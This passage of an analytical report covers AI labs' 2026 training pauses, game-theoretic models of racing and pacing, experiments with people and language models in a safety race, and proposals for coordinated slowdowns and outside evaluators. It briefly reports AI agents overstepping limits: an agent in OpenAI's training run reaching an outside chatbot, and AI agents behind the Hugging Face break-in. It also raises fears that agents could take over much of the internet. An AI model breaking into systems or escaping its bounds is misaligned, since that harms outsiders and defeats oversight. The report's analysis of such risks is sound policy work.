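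On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next frontier Claude model until January, the longest pause with a stated length. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that existing models remain available. The company wanted time to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur).

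Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop the next one. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models. The company is thus willing to wait alone for about a fifth as long as it would if its rivals had to wait too.

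### Whether the pauses changed anyone's place

By a rough calculation, a lab that made no progress during a pause would fall behind by about half a point on Epoch AI's index in two weeks and 1.6 points in six, at the frontier's current pace. Given the gaps between labs on 1 September, Anthropic could have lost first place in a six-week pause of this kind, but it would have taken more than four months to fall to third, behind Moonshot. OpenAI would have taken a little under four months to fall behind Moonshot.

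No announced stop is known to have lasted as long as six weeks, though OpenAI's September pause has no clear end date. The stops also covered only part of each company's work, so the real losses were probably smaller. Amodei nonetheless calls six weeks substantial, because leading American labs are often only a few months apart. In Gan's model, a lab that finishes six weeks after two equal rivals has about a 31% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if it had not been delayed.

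The pauses caused no obvious loss of position, judging by releases in the same weeks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, just after disclosing its summer pause, and OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the agent in OpenAI's training run reached the outside chatbot. OpenAI's second pause did not appear to hurt its products immediately, since the company still took part in the next round of flagship releases. It launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, eight days after Anthropic launched Fable 5.2.

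These dates are weak evidence of how much a pause sets a company back, because a company may release a model months after doing most of the training. Any loss from the September pause might not appear until 2027. Both leading labs also stopped work in August, which would have limited the effect on their relative positions. Companies can also choose when to pause. Anthropic announced its delay in the same month that it released a new flagship, when waiting for the next model probably hurt it less than usual.

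OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei describing "costly delays". Neither company is known to have put a figure on the cost. Both have an interest in making the cost sound large, since a costly pause is better proof of good intentions.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to Nolan, adding roughly $90 billion to the value of a company worth about $1.3 trillion. This is some evidence against the fear that shareholders would punish any delay. However, weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption may have affected the price. Shareholders might also object to a year-long delay even if they welcomed one of six weeks.

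A pause in training can help a company in the short run. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September 2026 because demand for Astra was straining its computing capacity. Some of the chips freed by a paused training run could serve paying customers instead. The pause would hurt the company later if rivals had better models by then.

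### Incidents, tests and forecasts

Until late September, labs mostly paused after something had gone wrong in their own systems. The incidents of July and September led to announced pauses, while Anthropic's June warning did not. OpenAI's August changes were a partial exception, because they also responded to its assessment that Astra might have reached the Critical level. That assessment was about what an existing model could do, so it was neither an accident nor a forecast about future models.

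The two later stops fit the pattern less well. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before its public release because of internal tests. Anthropic says that its November delay was not prompted by an incident or a credible concern about one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei instead argues that AI is surpassing people in one field after another and that developers must slow down enough to get through this period safely.

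The November delay is therefore the best evidence that a leading lab will stop because of what it expects to happen. But it followed a summer of incidents and growing criticism of Anthropic. Days before the company's stock market debut on 19 November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the day of the debut, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters. A company with no recent incidents and fewer critics might not have acted on the same forecast.

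Anthropic had also acted on a forecast in February, when it withdrew its open-ended pledge to stop because rivals might overtake a lab that paused. A different forecast led it to stop for six weeks later that year.

Amodei still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he expects to recognise that situation in time, or why he would then stop. The old pledge partly addressed the problem of recognising it in time, because it tied a halt to thresholds and tests, though imperfect ones.

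Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The company has also said it may extend its training delay if its safety and security work isn't good enough by January. If the gaps between companies haven't changed since September, the delay would threaten Anthropic's place among the top two only if it lasted until about the end of March.

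## Whether one developer's restraint changes what its rivals do

The value of a pause like Anthropic's depends partly on how other labs react to it. They might slow down too, because the pressure on them eases or their own haste starts to look bad. They might carry on as before, or speed up because first place now looks easier to win.

### One lab of three slows down

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan calculates what happens when one of three racing labs limits its capability research to a fixed share of its compute and the other two then choose the pace that suits them best. Before the change, each lab puts 50% of its compute into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. In the first row of the table, the one lab's limit is 0.06%, the share a common rule would set.

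| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three labs kept to the limit | Part of the common rule's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Even when one lab almost stops, its rivals drop only from 50% to 35%, which delays them by about two months under the model's equations. The risk falls to 57%, a reduction 27% as large as the same limit would bring if it bound all three labs.

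Most of that improvement comes from the restrained lab itself, which no longer adds much danger. If its rivals had stayed at 50%, the risk would still have fallen to about 61%. Their slower pace accounts for only about the last four points. In this model, restraint reduces the risk even if no rival slows down. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's precautions count, so a lab that drops out of contention helps only if the remaining labs become more careful.

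One lab's restraint makes all three labs more likely to avoid a catastrophe, but it mostly benefits the lab's rivals. The restrained lab's chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to about 1%. The lower risk of catastrophe limits the drop in its expected payoff to about a fifth, while each rival's expected payoff more than doubles.

### When rivals speed up instead

When one lab drops back, the others have reasons both to be more cautious and to move faster. Each remaining lab is now more likely to win, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe. But with one fewer serious competitor, a month's head start also adds more to a lab's chance of winning.

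In Gan's main case, if one of the three labs falls out of contention entirely, a head start becomes about an eighth more effective for each of the other two, but the amount each stands to lose grows by a quarter. The other two therefore become slightly more cautious. Before, they would wait another month only if the delay cut the cumulative hazard by at least 8.3%, and now a cut of about 7.5% is enough.

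For a small reduction in one lab's pace, Gan derives a simple condition. With N labs, the others slow down if

prize ÷ value of a lab's ordinary business > N × (N − 2)

and speed up if the prize is smaller than that. With two labs the right-hand side is zero, so the rival always slows down. With three labs the prize must be worth more than 3 times a lab's ordinary business, with four labs more than 8 times, and with eight labs more than 48 times. The main case has three labs and a prize worth exactly 3 times the ordinary business, so a slight reduction by one lab has no effect on the other two.

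If the condition is even roughly right, slight restraint by one of eight labs would make the others speed up a little, unless they expected an enormous prize, as some may. The effect would be weak in either direction, because even one lab's departure would barely change the chances of the other seven.

A leader's pause can also bring a distant follower back into the race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader can choose a safety level of at most its lead divided by the follower's enmity. With a lead of 0.5 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can be fully safe, and the follower has no reason to gamble. If the leader then pauses and restarts with a lead of 0.2, it can choose a safety level of only 0.4. The pause would be worth that loss only if it made precautions considerably easier. This is a reason for a leader to use its lead for safety late, when the danger is greatest, instead of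 giving it up early.

### How people respond to a careful opponent

In these models, the labs calculate their best reply exactly. Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people behave by having 338 online volunteers choose between safe and unsafe steps in a two-player race. Before each choice, players could see their opponent's last move, how far ahead or behind they were, and how much risk each player had built up.

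In a round, two safe players earned 1 point each and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If only one player was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 points and the other earned 0.6. The winner of the race received 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied received half that each. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of unsafe steps multiplied by the maximum risk.

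Under these rules, a player's best reply to a fully safe opponent is to be slightly less careful. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the expected length, and the maximum risk is 90%. If both players are always safe, each ends with 59 points. If one of them takes a single unsafe step, that player wins the whole prize at a 10% risk of a setback, for an expected 99 points. Taking only unsafe steps would earn an expected 12. Similarly, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the follower takes slightly less care than a fully safe leader.

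The volunteers were much less calculating than that. From the second round on, they chose unsafe steps 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers added the 10% group later, after behaviour in the first two groups didn't match their predictions.

The effect of unilateral restraint depends most on how a player who has been hasty responds to a safe opponent. The researchers estimate that when a player had just taken an unsafe step, the odds of another were about 2.7 times as high if the opponent had also been unsafe as if the opponent had been safe. For example, if 65% of such players would repeat an unsafe step against an unsafe opponent, only about 40% would repeat it against a safe one. Gan's labs respond less than this to a rival's restraint.

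But the estimate may exaggerate how much players copied each other, because some pairs may have been hasty throughout. A second analysis, which accounted for each pair's general level of haste, found a weaker link. For a player who had just been safe, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe reply by about a third, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

Players had roughly a third higher odds of making an unsafe choice for each step they were behind, but this weak link appeared mainly when both players had just been safe. Players who had just been unsafe against a safe opponent were, if anything, slightly more likely to stay unsafe the further ahead they were. A rival that overtakes a careful lab may therefore keep making unsafe choices once it is ahead, although the researchers didn't test that case separately.

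### How language models play the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the two-player race, each against a copy of itself. They recorded the choices of 60 players per model, 420 in all, and compared them with the choices of 340 people. They also trained a statistical model to predict each next move and measured which information it relied on most.

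| Player | Unsafe steps in the first five rounds | Most useful information for predicting the next move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap between the players |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Opponent's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | Nothing stood out |
| People | 56% | Opponent's last move |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

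A third Gemini model fell between the other two. Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe steps almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, so its opponent's behavior could have had little effect on its choices. GPT-5.4-nano chose unsafe steps about as often as people did, but the researchers could not identify a reason for its choices. A player's average rate of unsafe steps is therefore little help in predicting how it would respond to a more careful rival.

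Instructions affected the models much more than the race did. Pham and colleagues added a sentence to the instructions describing how the executive whose company the model was running felt about risk. Replacing the most cautious description with the boldest raised the share of unsafe steps by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among the human players, scores on a measure of risk attitude had almost no relation to how they played.

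In smaller trials with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe steps 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of players. Changing the number of players also changed the payoffs, so these figures don't isolate the effect of competition.

The models may not have understood the game well. Pham and colleagues gave a comprehension test to a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which wasn't one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a move changed the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time.

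Applying numbers from either experiment to real labs would be a mistake. The stakes were small, and a setback hurt only the player responsible. Players also saw their opponent's last choice immediately, which made it easy to respond to caution with caution. Labs see one another's products but little of the safety work behind them. Unlike real executives, though, the players couldn't talk to each other or make promises.

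The human experiment suggests that, contrary to a common assumption, at least some people who have been racing ease off when their opponent is visibly careful. A company's response probably depends on whether it can see that its rival has really slowed down.

### The case for a race to the top

Anthropic's leaders have long argued that a careful lab can ease the pressure on its rivals and that, if it is also successful, others will want to imitate it. Anthropic's leaders call this a "race to the top". Dario Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that the aim was to push other companies to do the right thing by setting an example, so that every company, not just Anthropic, could be the good guy.

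Amodei's example was interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model when it produces an answer. Anthropic invested in it before it had any commercial use. Amodei said the work helped attract researchers, and that other companies then started their own teams, some because they found it inspiring and others because they didn't want to look less responsible. Each time this happened, Anthropic lost an advantage and had to find another area to lead in, which he considered a good outcome.

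Customers can reinforce the example by buying from the lab they trust. Lawmakers can reinforce it too, because a practice is easier to require when a leading company already follows it and rivals can hardly claim that it is impossible or ruinous.

A race to the top depends on the careful lab staying at or near the front. If it falls far behind, it becomes an example of how caution loses. In Gan's model, a lab that slows to the common rule's pace finishes the takeoff period about four years after its rivals, which gives them little reason to follow it. The race to the top is therefore best suited to precautions that delay a lab only slightly. In Gan's model, the restraint that would reduce the danger most is also the hardest for a lab to demonstrate while remaining a successful competitor.

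### What other labs copied after 2023

Safety frameworks are the most visible test of the argument. Anthropic published the first major one in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024. That month, 16 companies promised at an international summit in Seoul to publish such policies. Meta published its framework in February 2025, and by the end of that year, 12 companies had published or updated one.

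The frameworks also share a basic design of capability thresholds, tests and matching safeguards. Anthropic's example probably helped to spread that design, but governments helped too. The British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and companies made the Seoul promise jointly rather than separately imitating one rival. California now requires large developers to publish a framework, which supports the argument about lawmakers but also means that further copying is no longer voluntary.

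Publishing a framework doesn't show that a company behaves differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited evidence on how well several developers' voluntary measures work in the long term. Better evidence would be a company paying for a safeguard or delaying a model because of its framework.

There is some evidence that one developer's restraint changes what its rivals do. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. Two months later OpenAI applied the safeguards for its High level to a new product, ChatGPT agent, over a similar concern. Both companies were following rules they had written earlier, and neither had to hold its model back for long.

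The strongest evidence of changed conduct is OpenAI's two-week training pause in August 2026. OpenAI paused partly because it judged that Astra might have reached the Critical level, at which the company's framework requires safeguards during development. If OpenAI adopted that framework partly because Anthropic had published one in 2023, Anthropic's example contributed to the pause. The other reason for the pause was the Hugging Face break-in, so it is hard to know whether the framework alone would have led to it.

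Weaker promises seem to spread among developers, as stronger ones do. Google DeepMind added a clause about rivals' conduct in February 2025, and OpenAI followed in April. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its open-ended pledge to stop, which it had introduced and which was the most demanding promise in the first framework. The companies kept that framework's format. Each may have reached its decision independently, but the sequence is the opposite of what a race to the top should produce.

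There is little sign that when one developer holds back a product, its rivals do the same. Anthropic had trained an early version of Claude by 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. Few people outside Anthropic knew about the decision at the time, so it could hardly have influenced rivals. Anthropic announced its 2026 delay, which makes it a better test. But the pauses that summer followed each company's own incidents, so they aren't evidence that one lab was responding to another's restraint.

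### Which kinds of safety customers pay for

Rivals have a stronger reason to copy a safety measure if it wins customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models when that happens. In its scenario, one developer supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it in a customer service chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers or it pays a penalty. The agencies can pay for extra safety training themselves, and the developer can make the model safer and charge more.

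In the model, a firm bears accident costs of b/n^β for each unit it sells, where b is how much accidents cost the firm, n is the amount of data used for safety training, and β is how quickly more data reduces accidents. The firm adds data until the next piece costs as much as it saves, so the amount it chooses is proportional to b^(1/(1+β)), or to the square root of b if β is 1.

That formula can be used to estimate what happens when outsiders bear part of the harm. If β is 1 and a firm bears only a quarter of the harm its accidents cause, it uses half as much safety data and has twice as many accidents as it would if it bore all the harm. If it bears none, it has no commercial reason to spend anything on safety.

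Competition can improve safety when firms bear the harm from their own accidents. A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, so safety is worth more to it than to the industry as a whole. With three firms whose products are halfway between unrelated and identical, each firm gains 1.67 times as much from lower accident costs as the industry would. If β is 1, each firm chooses 29% more safety data than would maximise the industry's combined profit. But extra competitors shrink each firm's profits, and each firm chooses less safety as the number of firms grows.

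The developer's incentive is weaker because it has to bargain for its reward. If it charges a flat subscription and has half the bargaining power, it receives half the value its safety work creates for its customers. Tsoy finds that it may therefore invest too little even from the industry's point of view, although the customers would collectively gain by paying it to do more. Frontier labs are in the developer's position, but the main model has only one developer, so it doesn't show how several would compete on safety.

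It also excludes catastrophic risks, where the market is likely to perform worst. Businesses can notice a chatbot that insults people or invents a refund policy and switch to a better one. The *International AI Safety Report* points to harms that companies have less reason to prevent because the damage is delayed, widely spread or hard to trace, such as intimate images generated of someone without their consent. The victim isn't the customer, so they can't punish the developer by taking their business elsewhere. The same is true of people who might die in an attack with a biological weapon.

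Some customers prefer less protection, such as businesses that want zero data retention. Customers who want a safer chatbot may still want the next model as soon as possible. A lab can win business with a reliable product, and its rivals will then try to match that reliability, but hardly anyone will pay a lab to develop new capabilities more slowly.

A fine or a successful lawsuit raises b by making the company pay for harm to others. Stronger legal liability could therefore extend the race to the top to harms that market pressure does not now discourage. Liability would work less well for a catastrophe whose damages exceeded what any company could pay.

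### Whether a careful lab adds one more racer

A lab that wants to lead by example must first build frontier models, so it joins the race it hopes to calm. Gan's results for different numbers of labs give a rough idea of how much harm an additional lab does.

| Labs | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 53% |
| Two racing labs and one at the common rule's pace | 57% |
| Three racing labs | 75% |
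| Four or five racing labs | 81% |

A third lab adds little danger if it is extremely restrained but a great deal if it races like the others. The first row depends on how the model counts danger. Gan's main version divides a fixed amount of danger among the labs. If each lab instead adds the same amount regardless of how many competitors it has, the model's equations give about 55% for two labs, which hardly changes the comparison.

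Defenders of such a lab reply that its safety research, its example and its advice to lawmakers make every other lab safer. Gan's figures suggest that, to make up for its own entry, a third lab that races would have to raise the productivity of safety research at all three labs by more than half. With an increase of exactly half, the risk is still 59%, allowing for the labs' tendency to race harder as safety improves. One lab might manage a large enough increase by freely sharing a major discovery, but an ordinary lead in safety practice would probably not be enough.

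Another reply is that if a careful lab gives up its place at the frontier, another company will take it. If that company would be less careful, the right comparison is between three racing labs and two racing labs with a careful third, and the careful lab lowers the risk from 75% to 57%. This reply works only if the lab behaves differently from the company it displaces. A lab that has better values but races just as fast doesn't lower the risk unless its safety work is also better.

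Anthropic's founding seems to have added a competitor to the race. Its founders left OpenAI, which continued without them. Anthropic has since taken the technical lead from OpenAI more than once, which gives OpenAI a reason to hurry that it would not otherwise have had. Nobody can know whether another company would have filled the same role, although the number of labs now close behind suggests that one might have.

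If Anthropic closed today, its chips and many of its researchers and customers would probably go to competitors, who could use them to move faster. In Gan's model, a departing lab's computing power leaves with it, so the model overstates what the public would gain from the closure. The argument against founding another frontier lab is therefore stronger than the argument for closing one. Neither argument justifies an existing lab in racing at full speed, since a lab can slow down without losing its staff and chips to rivals.

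## Voluntary agreements among developers

A lab that slows down alone gives its rivals little reason to follow. Under an agreement, each lab holds back only if the others do, so a lab that speeds up can expect the rest to speed up too. That expectation could restrain developers without a merger and, in theory, without a regulator. An agreement works only if the developers think the danger is large and can see what their rivals are doing.

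### When two rivals can restrain each other

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh calculate how large the danger has to be. In their model, two firms choose their speed of development at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race). A safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research and public institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once either firm goes above it, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

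A firm's profit grows at a rate a as its own capability advances at full speed, and shrinks at a smaller rate b as its rival's does. If both race, their profits grow at a rate of a − b. If both pace, which here means advancing exactly with the threshold, profits grow at g(a − b) and there is no risk. Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(a − b) to their growth. If the hazard is the same everywhere above the threshold, both firms are better off pacing when the hazard is higher than this:

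lower cutoff = (1 − g)(a − b)

Below the lower cutoff, an agreement to pace can't last, because either firm could break it and earn at least as much as in an all-out race, whatever its rival did.

The upper cutoff concerns a leader whose rival never slows down. If the leader paces for a while, it gives up growth of (1 − g)a but avoids the hazard. Its rival's progress hurts it either way, so b drops out:

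upper cutoff = (1 − g)a

Above the upper cutoff, a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival always races, so both firms always racing is no longer an equilibrium.

Suppose a is 2, b is 1 and g is 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The table gives each firm's expected future profits, discounted at a rate of 5, as a multiple of its starting profit rate.

| Hazard | Both always pace | Both always race | What can last |
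|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.222 | 0.235 | Only racing |
| 0.75 | 0.222 | 0.211 | Pacing or racing |
| 1.25 | 0.222 | 0.190 | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

The high discount rate matters in the first row. If the discount rate and the hazard added up to 5 or less, permanent pacing would still fail, but racing might not be the only possibility.

Whether a hazard of 0.5 is high depends on the unit of time. If the unit is ten years, racing raises profit growth from 5% to 10% a year, and the firms can agree to slow down once the hazard exceeds 5% a year. If the unit is one year, racing multiplies profits by 2.7 a year instead of 1.6, and the firms can agree only once the hazard exceeds 50% a year, which means about a 39% chance of disaster within 12 months. Leading AI companies have recently grown at closer to the second rate. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was higher than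 in the first half of the year. At that rate of growth, firms that care only about profit would agree to slow down only if they believed the danger was very high.

Reform inside the firms would make agreement easier. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace under a wider range of conditions if they counted the losses a disaster would cause society. A firm that considered a disaster ten times as bad as its own loss would pace at roughly a tenth of the hazard, or 5% a year instead of 50%.

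Between the cutoffs, the same two firms could end up pacing or racing, depending on what each expects of the other. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead considers waiting for its rival to catch up. If the rival then paces too, both are safe, but if it keeps racing, the leader earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. A credible promise could therefore move both firms from racing to pacing, even if there were no fine for breaking it.

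The firms also have to start early enough, because models already above the threshold remain dangerous during a pause. At a hazard of 0.75 in the example, two firms that are level with each other would wait for safety to catch up only if the wait were shorter than about 0.05 units of time. That is six months if the unit is ten years, or two and a half weeks if it is one year. If they were further above the threshold than that, they would keep racing.

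Faster safety research makes pacing easier because firms that keep to the threshold give up less growth. If g rises to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Racing labs in Gan's model responded to better safety research by speeding up, so the same research could be considerably more valuable to labs with an agreement.

Real developers would find it harder to agree than the two firms in the game, which know where the threshold is and how high the hazard is. Real labs disagree about both. A firm that underestimates the hazard may race when it would be better off pacing. With eight companies near the frontier, one such firm might be enough to break an agreement.

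### Breaches that rivals notice too late

Labs often use new models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not learn of a breach for some time. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. The capability becomes public and starts to affect profits and risk when it is deployed. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead that its rival can't remove by racing later.

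The table applies their formula to the same example and gives the longest lag at which pacing can still last.

| Hazard | Longest lag if the unit of time is one year | Longest lag if it is ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | About 1 week | About 3 months |
| 0.75 | About 8 weeks | About 18 months |
| 0.9 | About 18 weeks | About 3.5 years |
| 1 or more | Any | Any |

Secrecy matters most when the danger is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile. It also matters more in a fast-growing industry, where a firm can gain a lot in a few weeks. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by letting an outside evaluator such as METR track it.

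### Proposals for slowing down together

A practical agreement needs a trigger that every developer can recognise. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed using tests for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help develop a biological weapon. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers, or outside testers, check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, and does the same with similar models.
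3. The other developers learn of the result and pause work on similar models too.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

The third step gives the scheme its main advantage over a pause by a single lab. A lab that finds a danger can stop without giving its rivals a lead, so it has less reason to ignore the result. The scheme is also narrower than a general moratorium, since no lab stops until a model fails.

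But a developer can avoid triggering a pause by not testing its models. Alaga and Schuett expect some developers to skip the tests because testing delays a release. They suggest protected channels for whistleblowers, or an outside body with the right to read documents and interview staff, as remedies. They don't specify how dangerous a model must be to fail or what makes another model "similar". The definition of "similar" could determine whether the scheme is fair, because a rival whose model didn't meet it could keep working and catch up.

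In July 2026, employees of the leading labs asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. Their short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had 1,171 signatures at one count and, according to Fudenberg and Koh, later reached 1,386. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

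The signatories didn't call for an immediate slowdown or commit their employers to one. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he had signed to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. Each lab would know that the others saw the problem, and that the others knew it saw the problem too. This is useful when firms could either race or pace themselves and are unsure what their rivals will do. Schulman also wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved.

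In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) set out a fuller plan and gave two reasons for acting now. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helped to build its successors. The second was that the Hugging Face attack had shown that groups of AI agents could behave in ways nobody intended. He feared that a similar group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

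He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He now argued that researchers could learn a great deal from the models they had, and that an extra year or two of that work could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan has three steps, which he says need not happen strictly in order:

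1. Every frontier company gives independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

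Anthropic committed itself to the first step whatever its rivals did. The others depend on other companies and governments.

OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. ABC News reports that he saw no need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before addressing safety. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that xAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also expressed support. The heads of four of the five leading American developers therefore publicly favoured some form of pacing, though only the promises about evaluators were specific.

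Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train AI, disagreed. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports his view that each company is responsible for its own products and shouldn't release one it isn't confident about. This view doesn't address harm to outsiders, or accidents before release such as the Hugging Face attack. President Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

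### The White House Accord

Less than three weeks after Amodei's essay, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They include all five leading American developers but none of the three Chinese ones. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting on 29 September but did not sign.

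The one-page text, much of which appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), sets out four layers of checks. Each company promised to:

- monitor its models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and make sure they don't break into other systems;
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
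- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check the controls too;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the work and receive the reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and accepted that it might later make sense to turn these steps into law.

The Accord does not commit developers to slow down, and it includes no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an invitation to press ahead and "police yourselves". According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord also has no common auditor or single testing method. Two companies could therefore keep their promises while holding their models to quite different standards.

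The Accord is thus mostly an agreement to reform each company internally. If the companies keep it, they may have fewer accidents, but they will still have as much reason to hurry. The regular meetings could eventually produce something stronger, although two months later OpenAI was still complaining that it didn't know whether other labs had comparable standards.

On 4 October Trump announced an interagency group called the Super Intelligence Force. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, the group is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027. Its main task is to coordinate federal policy so that the United States continues to lead in AI, a goal that is hard to reconcile with a slowdown.

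### Evaluators inside the labs

Anthropic has taken the best-documented steps on outside evaluation since the Accord, though it had promised them beforehand. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had office space, company computers and access to internal systems, as reported in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

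Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can remove information in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to a removal without revealing what was taken out. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

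These terms followed difficult negotiations. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic later became more flexible, according to a person familiar with the talks.

The remaining restrictions could significantly affect pacing. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic regards details of its training and computing power as commercial secrets. Rivals would want those details to check whether Anthropic was keeping to an agreed pace. An evaluator could avoid the problem by publishing only whether the company had stayed within the limit, but rivals would have to trust the evaluator, and it would have to report promptly. If it noticed a breach at once but took three months to announce it, the other labs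 would face a three-month lag.

It is also hard to keep evaluators independent, because labs choose them and may pay them. Anthropic, for example, directly funds the consulting company Accenture to evaluate its models. *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, in The Straits Times, reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. Anthropic says the money should eventually come from a shared fund or from governments.

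On the day Anthropic announced the arrangement, more than 100 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter about evaluators' independence. They said an evaluator should do no other significant business with frontier companies and should not accept payment that depends on its findings. Accenture might struggle to meet the first condition because it helps businesses and governments adopt AI. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

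### What competition law allows

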